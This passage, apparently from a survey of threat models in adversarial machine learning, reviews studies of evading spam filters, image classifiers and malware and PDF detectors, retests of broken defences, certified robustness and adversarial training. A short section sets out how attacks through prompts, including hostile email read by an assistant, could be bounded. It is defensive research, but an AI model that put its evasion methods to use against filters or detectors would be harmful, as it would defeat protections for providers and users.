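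If the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the lowest-cost attack on a linear filter changes only one feature, the one with the most weight in the filter per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that their procedure can get as close to the minimum cost as the spammer likes with a polynomial number of queries.

Many filters record only whether a word is present, so the attacker cannot adjust a feature gradually. Working out whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is then NP-complete, but she can evade the filter with few changes without knowing this. She starts with an ordinary message that the filter accepts and works back towards the message she wants to send. At each step, she removes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. When no such step remains, she has made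 at most twice as many changes to her intended message as necessary, provided all word changes count equally.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer mostly worked from a list of either 23,000 dictionary words or 1,000 words. In every setting, at least half of the successful runs ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst ended 50% above it. The attack could not start in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, because no word in the two starting messages flipped the verdict. Lowd and Meek expected a spammer could fix this by starting from a different pair.

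The typical number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and one run took almost 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse, and say that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could succeed with far fewer queries. Even so, the result supports assuming full knowledge only where the attacker can make many queries. A provider could obstruct the search by closing an account that sends thousands of near-identical test messages. The proofs also assume that the filter is linear, that it doesn't change during the search, and that the spammer knows which features it uses.

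A learner who restricts attackers to queries still has to test his defence against attackers who use them well. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine published defences this way, using black-box attackers of varying strength who adapt to each defence.

### What happened when informed attackers retested defences

Most attacks on neural networks start from the clean image and follow the gradient of the classifier's loss in repeated small steps, staying within the budget. The attacker computes the gradient from the network itself. A defence that spoils the gradient can therefore look strong even if all the altered images that fooled the network before still fool it.

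Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this had happened often. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came from papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers, and seven relied on spoiled gradients. The attackers got round them in three ways:

- Some defences put the image through a step with no usable gradient, for example to remove noise. The attacker runs the step as usual, but treats its output as equal to its input when she computes the gradient.
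- Some make random changes to the image or the network, so that a gradient from one run misleads her. She averages the gradient over many runs.
- Some repeat a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. She rewrites the problem in different variables, so that she no longer has to compute a gradient through the repetitions.

Athalye and colleagues kept to the perturbation set that each paper specified. Their attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Some of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. An adversarial training method by Madry and colleagues, which did not depend on spoiled gradients, was still 47% accurate under attack, and the attacks did not contradict their claims about it.

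The nine papers had already assumed a well-informed attacker. Most of them went wrong when they tried to play her part, because they ran attacks that could not work against their particular defence and took the failure as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues list some symptoms that a reader can check for in a paper's results:

- an attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many;
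- an attack that ignores the gradient does better than one that uses it;
- random guesses within the budget find errors that the gradient attack misses;
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs, or a much larger budget barely helps.

They warn that these symptoms may not reveal every case.

Researchers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. For most, accuracy under attack fell to the level of a baseline model. Before submitting their paper, they contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences. One team did not reply, and the rest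 acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues' attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Often the original testers had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a quantity that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search would have missed working attacks. Against defences that try to detect altered images, Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by altering the attack image until the network's internal representation of it matched that of an ordinary picture from another class.

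Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but they chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail. Nor do they claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. Their sample does show that in 2020, peer review and an adaptive test by a defence's own authors were weak evidence that the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language models in 2025, when most of the published defences they retested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

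Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly answers this with a tool that assembles attacks from components of earlier ones. On 24 defences, it matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard fixed set of attacks at the time. For ten of the models, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. These results suggest that a fixed benchmark can overstate a defence's robustness, and the tool gives reviewers an easy second check. But a tool built from known components may well miss a weakness that only a new kind of attack would exploit.

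These retests concern defences whose main evidence is that some attack failed. If a mathematical proof shows that no change in the perturbation set alters the output, that guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues therefore left two defences with provable claims out of their study. Such guarantees often require too much computation for large models, and they don't cover changes outside the set.

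### When the secret is a random draw

A defence that makes a fresh random choice for each input is partly known to the attacker and partly secret. Athalye and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the model, the defence and the probability of each choice, but not which choice the defence will make. Carlini and colleagues accept this as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. The random choice meets both of their conditions because it changes with every input and past choices don't help predict the next.

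They contrast it with a single fixed random vector that the learner adds to every output. An attacker who can work out what an output should have been can subtract that from the output she sees to recover the secret vector.

How much a fresh random draw helps the defender depends on whether one attack can work against every draw. Suppose an email provider has two filters and picks one at random for each message. The spammer's budget lets her fool either filter if she knows which one she faces. If one edit fools both, randomising doesn't help the provider. If every edit that fools one filter fails against the other, her chance of success falls from certainty to one half. An attacker can search for an edit that fools both by averaging the gradient over many draws, and Athalye and colleagues used this method to beat the randomised defences in their study.

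There are theoretical reasons to expect randomisation to help. Pinot and colleagues (2020) showed that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that does better. Meunier and colleagues (2021) showed that when both sides can randomise, the best result each side can guarantee is the same. In that idealised game, the learner loses nothing by revealing the probabilities with which he chooses among classifiers. Neither result implies that a particular randomised defence uses the right probabilities, or that its component models fail on different inputs.

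Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit of randomisation. If each attempt gets a new random draw and succeeds half the time, a spammer with three attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%. A threat model for a randomised defence should therefore state how many attempts the attacker has and whether one success is enough.

### The objection that full knowledge is rare

Most of the evidence so far concerns what an informed attacker can do. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, between April and July 2023, to find out how many organisations give outsiders the access that such attacks require. Only 4.1% (about 11 people) described a system where a third party could both obtain the model and send it inputs. The share rose to 34.6% when the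 third party did not need to have the model.

Outsiders could send no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and as many as they liked in about 16%. In total, roughly 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000. Most organisations surveyed would not allow outsiders enough queries for an attack like Lowd and Meek's, which typically took at least 9,000. Another 7.4% of respondents accepted inputs from outsiders without showing them any output, so an attacker would have to rely on a substitute model without feedback.

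The survey has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, leans towards Europe and North America, and includes many incomplete answers. Grosse and colleagues note that respondents could report only the channels they knew about, so the true exposure may be larger. Two other findings weaken the case for relying on restricted access. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third party's model, and an attacker may be able to get the same starting model. The survey also found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of security and how much access outsiders had, so restricted access may be a by-product of how a company sells its service. A new product could then end the restriction without anyone treating the change as a security decision.

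Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2023 that research should take account of what attacks cost. Grosse and colleagues echo their observation that "attackers don't compute gradients". This is a fair criticism of papers that consider only the most sophisticated method, but a weaker argument about what attackers know, since Lowd and Meek's spammer doesn't compute gradients either and learns by sending messages and watching which ones arrive.

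Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and advise most companies against building robust models at all. Their argument rests on a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company gives up by switching to a robust model. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes only its usual rate of errors on attacks. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

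z = A × p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, z is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the extra cost of training it.

Real robust models lose more accuracy than that. In the collection that Fenaux and colleagues tested, defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.7% accuracy on clean images, against 94.0% for undefended ones. With a gap of 6.3 points, a company would break even on the defense only if about 6.7% of its inputs were attacks. But if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even rate falls to about 0.7%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude in cases like loan fraud, where the money may be impossible to recover.

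This is a sound way to decide whether to pay for a defence, but not to decide which attacker to test it against. A company that expects few informed attackers might reasonably buy no defence, or a cheap one that only stops uninformed attackers. If it does buy one, it still needs to test it against an informed attacker to find out whether it stops informed attackers too.

### Whether openness makes a system less secure

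Kerckhoffs's principle leaves open whether a learner who plans for an informed attacker should also inform her. Fenaux and colleagues studied a narrow version of this question. The learner chooses between a defended and an undefended model, and the attacker chooses whether to build her attack on a defended or an undefended substitute. They choose simultaneously if the learner keeps his choice secret, and she chooses second if he discloses it.

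The attacker usually does better when her substitute model matches the learner's, so knowing which model he chose helps her. Disclosing his choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. The median increase came from the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| | Undefended model | Defended model |
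|---|---|---|
| **Undefended substitute** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended substitute** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A learner who must announce which model is in use should choose the defended one, which gives an expected error rate of 36.41%. If the learner can keep the choice secret, they should use the undefended model 21.53% of the time, which lowers the expected error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%.

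But Fenaux and colleagues let the open learner announce only a definite choice. If he instead published the probabilities of his choices and kept each random draw secret, the attacker's two options would both give 36.07%, and she would gain nothing from knowing the probabilities. In this game, the learner's small loss from openness comes entirely from revealing the draw, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows him to keep secret.

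The learner loses even less from disclosure when the attacker can pick the best of the nine attacks, as a real attacker presumably would. The loss is then zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues think their results point to a wider conflict between transparency and security, and they expect secrecy to help more when a learner can mix several different defences. They did not test that expectation, and their experiment covers only one yes-or-no fact about a model, which reveals far less than publishing the weights would.

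### Checking each secret a defence relies on

A threat model that assumes the attacker has less than full knowledge relies on one or more secrets. Whoever writes it should be able to list these secrets, along with how each could leak and whether the learner could replace it afterwards.

| Secret | How it could leak | Can the learner replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the defence works | Staff, documents, stolen software, or patient testing from outside | Only by designing another defence |
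| The model's weights | Theft, queries, or a public model that the learner started from | By retraining, though attacks on the old model may still work |
| Whether the model has a defence | The attacker tries an attack suited to each case | No, since there are only two possibilities |
| A fixed random change to every output | Comparing actual outputs with expected ones | Yes, but queries expose the new one in the same way |
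| A fresh random draw for each input | The attacker sees the draw before she commits to her input | Yes, every input brings a new one |

Query limits restrict what the attacker can do, not what the attacker knows, so they don't belong on this list. The learner can enforce them even if the attacker knows exactly what they are, but should still count how many accounts one person could open.

If a secret could easily leak and would be hard to replace, the learner should test the model both with and without the attacker knowing it. The gap between the two results shows how much of the protection depends on the secret. For example, Fenaux and colleagues found that the best attack on defended CIFAR-10 models produced an error rate of 16.89% when the attacker used only undefended substitute models, and 29.47% when she could also use defended ones. Most published benchmarks of such attacks had used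 only undefended substitutes, so their results correspond to the lower figure.

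## Choosing the set of changes the attacker can make

After an email provider decides what a spammer knows about its filter, it must decide what changes she can make to a message. She controls the text and images, but not the provider's own record of which server delivered them. The message must also carry a pitch and a working link to be worth sending. The perturbation set should contain the changes to the model's input that facts like these allow, so the learner should collect the facts before he picks a formula for the set.

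Researchers often start with a formula for limiting the attacker's changes. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik (2023) compares the cost functions that different fields use for this purpose and calls all the common ones "highly stylized". Early security work mostly used the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, while work on images uses ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Vorobeychik attributes the difference to research conventions rather than threat analysis. Papers on networks usually cap the number of links the attacker can add or remove. Papers on strategic classification, which covers cases such as college applicants who pay for test preparation, tend to assume that effort is proportional to the size of the change, for mathematical convenience.

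### Four kinds of set

| Kind of set | What it contains | What the learner must know to write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Every input within a given distance of the clean instance | A norm, a radius and a scale for each feature |
| Limit on the number of features | Every input that differs from the clean instance in at most K features | K, and whether she can delete, add or alter a feature |
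| Cost traded against success | No fixed boundary: she changes the input for as long as the gain exceeds the cost | What each change costs her, and how much she values a better score |
| Working objects | Every real file, message or physical object that still does its job | What counts as working, how to test for it, and what tools she has |

The norm ball requires the least from the learner, but he can easily get the scale wrong. If one feature counts words and another measures the message's size in bytes, a radius of 2 allows a change of two words or two bytes. Researchers often divide each feature by its standard deviation to put them on one scale. The radius is then a multiple of how much ordinary messages vary, which may have little to do with how much a spammer can change a message.

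Limiting how many features the attacker can change avoids the need to choose a distance measure. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, credit Globerson and Roweis (2006) with a learning algorithm that withstands an attacker who deletes features at test time. If the attacker can delete K features, the worst case for a linear filter is easy to find, because she removes the K that add most to the score. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above zero, and a message contains four words with weights 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a score of 6. If she can only delete two words, the lowest score she can reach is 1, and the filter still blocks the message. But if one of her two changes can be an addition, she can delete the word with weight 3 and add an ordinary word with weight −4, which lowers the score to −1 and gets the message through. A deletion limit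 therefore suits sensors that might fail or be covered up, but not spam, where the attacker can also add words.

The third kind of set has no hard limit. Li and Vorobeychik's attacker weighs her chance of evading the classifier against the cost of changing her message. A common way to write this is

minimise f(x′) + λ c(x, x′) over x′,

where f is the classifier's malice score, c is the cost of turning x into x′, and λ is how much she cares about that cost. Take the two-feature filter from earlier, which blocks a message when x₁ − x₂ is above zero, and let c be the squared straight-line distance. Her best change is −w / (2λ), where w = (1, −1) holds the filter's weights. With λ = 0.25, she removes two spam-like words and adds two ordinary ones, which moves the message from (6, 3) to (4, 5) and past the filter. If the provider doubles both weights, the filter blocks exactly the same messages,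 but the formula now has her change four words of each kind. A value for λ therefore means nothing unless the learner also fixes the scale of the score.

Li and Vorobeychik assume that the learner knows how the attacker responds to any classifier. They also assume that each malicious example in the training data is the message its sender would ideally send. The second assumption is doubtful if an email provider collected the spam while an older filter was running, since the spammers may already have disguised it.

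They also point out that a norm can be a poor measure of the attacker's cost. Replacing a word with a synonym counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, but barely weakens a spammer's advertisement, while deleting the product's name counts as one change and ruins it. Their alternative cost function groups words that can replace each other.

### Features and the files behind them

A malware detector works on a list of features that another program extracts from each file. In many experiments the attacker edits this list directly. A real attacker has to edit the file and can't always get the features she wants.

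*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains how attacks on features relate to attacks on the objects themselves. The function φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). For software, φ usually has no inverse and no gradient. An attacker who has found features that would fool the detector therefore can't invert φ to get a program with those features, or use its gradient to choose edits that bring her program closer to them.

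Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints. Their comparison of published attacks shows that the constraints apply differently to images and software.

| Constraint | A standard attack on image classifiers | Their attack on Android malware detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes she can make | Any pixel, within the range of valid values | Adding code taken from harmless apps |
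| What the object must still do | Show the same thing, which a norm bound is meant to ensure | Run as before, which it does because the added code never runs |
| What must look right to a person | The picture, which the same norm bound is meant to ensure | The app, which contains real code, installs and starts |
| Which automatic clean-up it must survive | None considered | Tools that remove unused code |

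For images, a single number replaces two of the four constraints. Software has no comparable number, so the learner has to know what the malware does and which tools will process the file.

The constraints also change the result of the attack. To add one harmless-looking feature to an app, the attacker must transplant a piece of code along with everything it needs to be valid, such as its parameters and the classes it refers to. These dependencies add other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, and some may make the app look more malicious. Their attack collected pieces of code for the 500 features that counted most towards a harmless verdict, and discarded any piece whose features added up to a malicious score. It also let each piece add at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

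They tested the attack on a dataset of about 170,000 apps, against a linear detector called DREBIN and a hardened version with more even weights, which forces an attacker to alter more features. DREBIN correctly flagged 5,330 malicious apps in the test set, and the hardened version flagged 4,108. The attack got every one of these past the detector that had flagged it, not counting apps on which the transplanting tool crashed. A typical app took a few minutes. The hardening did make the attacker add more features, but she could do so easily, and nothing limited how many she could add.

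Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on the features exists under the corresponding feature constraints. The learner can therefore rule out real attacks without building any, by showing that no permitted change to the features fools the model. But this works only if the feature constraints allow everything that a real object could produce, and a norm ball usually doesn't. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can add many instructions that do nothing to malware, which moves its features a long way without affecting how it works. A norm ball therefore leaves out many working files. It also contains files that don't work, because a change as small as deleting a single JavaScript tag can disable the malware.

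### An experiment with PDF malware

Tong and colleagues measured how much this mismatch matters in practice, using four versions of published detectors for malicious PDF files. SL2013 and its successor Hidost classify a file by how its objects refer to each other. The other two are variants of PDFRate, which classifies a file by its content and by details such as file size. These variants differ only in whether their features are numeric or yes-or-no.

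The EvadeML attack modifies real files and requires only the detector's scores. It randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, then opens each variant in an isolated test environment to check that it still does harm. It uses the most promising variants to produce the next generation, for up to 20 generations.

Tong and colleagues defended each detector by repeatedly attacking it, adding the successful evasions to the training data, and retraining it. They ran this process once with EvadeML, using 40 malicious files, and once with a simulated attacker that edits the features directly and is penalized for the squared distance it moves them. They then ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table gives the percentage of those files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector.

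| Detector | No defence | Retrained on feature changes | Retrained on feature changes, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | Not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

After training against the simulated attacker, the two structure-based detectors still let about a third of the files through, although retraining on the real attack showed that a much better detector was possible. The same simulated attacker was good enough for the numerical PDFRate. The choice of features therefore affects whether a simple perturbation set works, and the learner can't tell whether it does without testing on real files.

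A simple repair closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost, as the column for conserved features shows. Tong and colleagues forbade the simulated attacker to change conserved features, which can't be changed individually without breaking the malware. They found only 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features, including the path to a script that runs when the file opens, and 7 among Hidost's 961. A standard statistical method missed most of them in SL2013. Of the 8 features it picked as most useful, only 3 were conserved, because many of the best clues, such as whether the file names an author, are things a malware writer could easily change.

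The detectors retrained on EvadeML stopped at least 96% of its attacks but did badly against several attacks they weren't trained on. Against MalGAN, which adds features chosen by a neural network, they mostly stopped nothing, while detectors trained with conserved features stopped every attempt. Another attack disguised key tags by writing them as character codes. The numerical PDFRate stopped 30% of these attacks when trained on EvadeML and 100% when trained on feature changes.

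These results come from one file format and one kind of classifier, and a few points' difference on 100 files could be chance. Tong and colleagues also didn't build MalGAN's variants as actual PDFs. They argue that the attack only adds features, which an attacker could do by inserting the matching objects. Still, the experiment supports defining the set of changes in terms of features, but using the real objects to list what the attacker can't change.

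### Reporting a result that stops at the features

Building real objects is often too much work, and an experiment on features alone can still be useful if its report makes the limits clear. A good example is *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026), which attacks three models that classify network traffic records as harmless or malicious. Two, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, are pretrained models that classify new rows using labelled rows supplied alongside them. The third, XGBoost, is a conventional model trained on the task.

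The attacker could change every feature by up to a fixed number of standard deviations, between 0.05 and 0.50. The attack did not have to keep the altered features consistent with each other, for example by keeping the average packet length no greater than the maximum. Nassiri and colleagues therefore write that their results measure "model-space vulnerability" and do not show that the altered rows correspond to traffic anyone could send.

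They also compared the attack with random noise of the same size. On one of the two datasets, at a budget of 0.05, the share of rows where TabICL's prediction changed was 35.1 percentage points higher under the attack than under noise. At 0.50 the gap was only 0.6 points, so although the attack's success rate was high, almost any change of that size would have done as well.

In the main result for XGBoost on the other dataset, the attack changed 64.7% of the predictions that had been correct, compared with 26.1% for random noise. The attack had a budget of 0.5 standard deviations and could change every feature, with no check that the altered rows were valid traffic. Without these conditions, the 64.7% could mislead readers into thinking that intruders can usually evade such a detector. The figure also counts any changed prediction, not only malicious rows that the model now accepts. A report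 on intruders should give the figure for those rows separately.

### Attackers who don't need a starting point

All four kinds of set above assume the attacker has a clean instance, or at least an original object, to change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues dispute this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They sort attackers by what the attacker may submit, and look for a realistic case of each type.

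| What she may submit | Does she start from a given input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | Yes | They found no convincing one |
| Any change that keeps the content | Yes | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary | No | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Anything that carries her payload | No | Spam and malware |
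| Anything at all | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The boxing pirate doesn't mind if viewers notice that the picture is cropped, because they are on his side. The banned visitor can wear any disguise that leaves a believable face showing, however different it is from his own. Gilmer and colleagues concede that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, but they argue that an attacker who can't manage one will usually make a bigger change or start from a different input.

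The most common example that papers use to justify small perturbations is a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. A car that can cope with a missing stop sign gains little from a classifier that resists subtle changes to the sign.

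The simplest attack, the test-set attack, requires no changes. The attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. A defended model can be easier to attack this way, because many defences lower accuracy on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues found an average accuracy of 94.0% without a defence and 87.7% with one. At those accuracies, an attacker who submits pictures at random would need about 17 tries on average to find an error in the undefended model, but about 8 in the defended one.

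Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with the others about how much the test-set attack shows. He argues that the total number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them on other models. His objection is fair when the attacker needs a particular input to succeed. But when any error will do and she can try as often as she likes, ordinary mistakes are also easy to find, and she can repeat one by submitting the same input again.

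### What a certificate covers

Some defences come with a proof instead of a record of failed attacks. The most widely applicable method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an input with random noise added, and outputs the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, the answer can't change for any input within a straight-line distance of

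r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.64 (ignoring sampling error, which makes the provable radius a little smaller). This radius is the input's certificate.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users will read more into a certificate than it contains. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different output. It doesn't show that the output is right, or that nobody has altered the input. Researchers certify clean inputs with known labels in their experiments, but a learner in use certifies every input it receives, without knowing the correct label or whether someone has altered the input.

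For example, suppose a filter blocks any message with more than 4 spam-like words, and a message arrives with 1. The certificate has a radius of 3. If the spammer can remove at most 2 words, the original had at most 3, so the filter would have accepted it too. But if she removed 5 words from a message that had 6, the attack succeeded and the radius is still 3. The learner can therefore use the certificate to rule out a successful attack only if he knows her budget.

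The learner also needs the right norm. Cullen and colleagues work out how much a certificate still guarantees when the attacker's limit uses a different norm. For an input with d numbers, a certified ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r / √d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.012, or roughly three of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. The proof doesn't cover larger changes to every pixel, so they may or may not fool the model. Such certificates normally don't cover rotating or shifting the picture either.

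Cullen and colleagues discuss the objection that partial protection is better than none. They accept that a certificate can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to lead companies to neglect other measures. This is plausible, though they give no example of a company doing so. Their point about certified attacks is stronger because it follows from the definition and doesn't depend on how anyone behaves.

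### The case for the norm ball

Researchers usually defend the norm ball as a necessary test that they can actually run. An attacker who can make any change that keeps a picture's content can make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails on tiny changes also fails against this attacker. Researchers can establish this without defining "content". Every altered picture in a small ball also has a known label. Gilmer and colleagues say that early researchers hoped a solution to this toy problem would carry over to others.

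For images this is a good argument for running the test, but passing it is little evidence that a model can withstand larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence at the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which had held up against repeated attempts to break it inside its ℓ∞ ball. They altered only the background of each picture, without limiting the size of the change. The digits were still easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the picture also caused a mistake after a median of 6 tries.

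The argument that the test is necessary assumes that the attacker can produce everything in the ball. She can for digital images, but not for files. Retraining the yes-or-no version of PDFRate on feature changes took several rounds because the simulated attacker kept finding ways past it, yet EvadeML failed on all 100 files. The feature test's warning was still partly right, because the undefended version later proved vulnerable to an attack that imitates harmless files. A failed test on features is a reason to look for a real attack, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

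The test is also hard to carry out, because finding the worst input in a norm ball is NP-hard in general for neural networks. Most papers therefore report the results of an attack that may have missed that input. Many of the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues retested had looked strong because earlier attacks had missed the worst inputs. For attackers with more freedom, Gilmer and colleagues suggest leaving some kinds of change out of training, then testing on them. This shows whether a defence copes with changes its designer didn't plan for, though it doesn't find the worst case either.

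### Prompts to language models

Someone who attacks a language model through its prompt usually writes the whole input, so there is no clean instance to measure her changes against, and she has no reason to stay close to one. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, she can submit either any input or only inputs that carry her request.

The learner could still define a distance, such as the number of words that differ from some ordinary prompt, but distance between texts is a poor guide to meaning. Changing "stop" to "start" in a question about fires reverses the request with a single word, while a full paraphrase keeps the request even though nearly every word is different. Vorobeychik describes attempts to fix this by representing words as lists of numbers, so that words with similar meanings are close together. This improves on counting changed words but doesn't capture the meaning of a sentence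 well enough.

Every model limits the length of its input, but that limit rules out very little. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody can search them all, and a set that includes nearly every prompt anyone might write doesn't help the learner decide which ones to defend against.

A new prompt also lacks a known label, because it has no original to inherit one from. Someone has to judge whether the model's answer was acceptable, and people can disagree. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacks has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Researchers could agree on what would count as robustness within a norm ball, but the paper, which also calls this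 a toy problem, says that even it remains largely unsolved.

A threat model for prompts can still limit the attacker by her access rather than by distance. If an assistant summarises incoming email, an outsider controls the text of her own message but not the user's or operator's instructions. The learner can state which parts of the input she writes, how long they can be, how many attempts she gets, and what the assistant can do if she succeeds. He can check each of these limits against the system and enforce some of them in ordinary software. These limits don't restrict the wording of her message, so testing a fixed list of known attack prompts gives little evidence about other prompts she could write.

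## Training against a stated set, and what happens when the set is wrong

Once the learner has written down a perturbation set, he can train the model on it. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, look instead for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each example that the attacker could produce:

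minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, S for the perturbation set and L for the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the learner solves the outer minimization, as in Bob's choice of which price to verify. If the learner gets this loss close to zero, almost no change in S can fool the model, but changes outside S still might.

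### Adversarial training step by step

For a network that classifies pictures, adversarial training works like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Add a random change to each picture, within the budget.
3. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now moved further than the budget allows, pull it back to the limit. Repeat this several times.
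4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
5. Go on to the next batch and search for new changes, since the old ones suited the old weights.

The perturbation set determines the limits in steps 2 and 3. Step 4 also depends on it, because the original labels are right only if no change in the set alters what the picture shows.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps (an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255). They repeated step 3 seven times, so each weight update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. After a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly.

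Step 4 treats the altered pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, where the gradient at the worst input is also a valid gradient for the maximum. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and step 3 finds only an approximate maximum. Still, the loss on altered pictures fell steadily in the experiments.

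How well training searches the set for attacks matters as much as the set itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacks found with a single large step instead of several small ones, it learned to resist the one-step attack but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. The learner had specified the right set, but training covered only the small part of it that the one-step search reached.

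### How well it works now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 8/255. In its April 2026 version, the best model was by Bartoldson and colleagues and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The model is a very large network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to the original dataset, but it still gets about a quarter of the test pictures wrong under attack.

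Two other figures are higher. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. An attack that worked around the extra operation's unhelpful gradient then reduced this to 73.10%, below the score of the network without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a different type of network. That model was not on the April leaderboard, and its score was measured with AutoAttack alone, so 73.71% is safer to quote.

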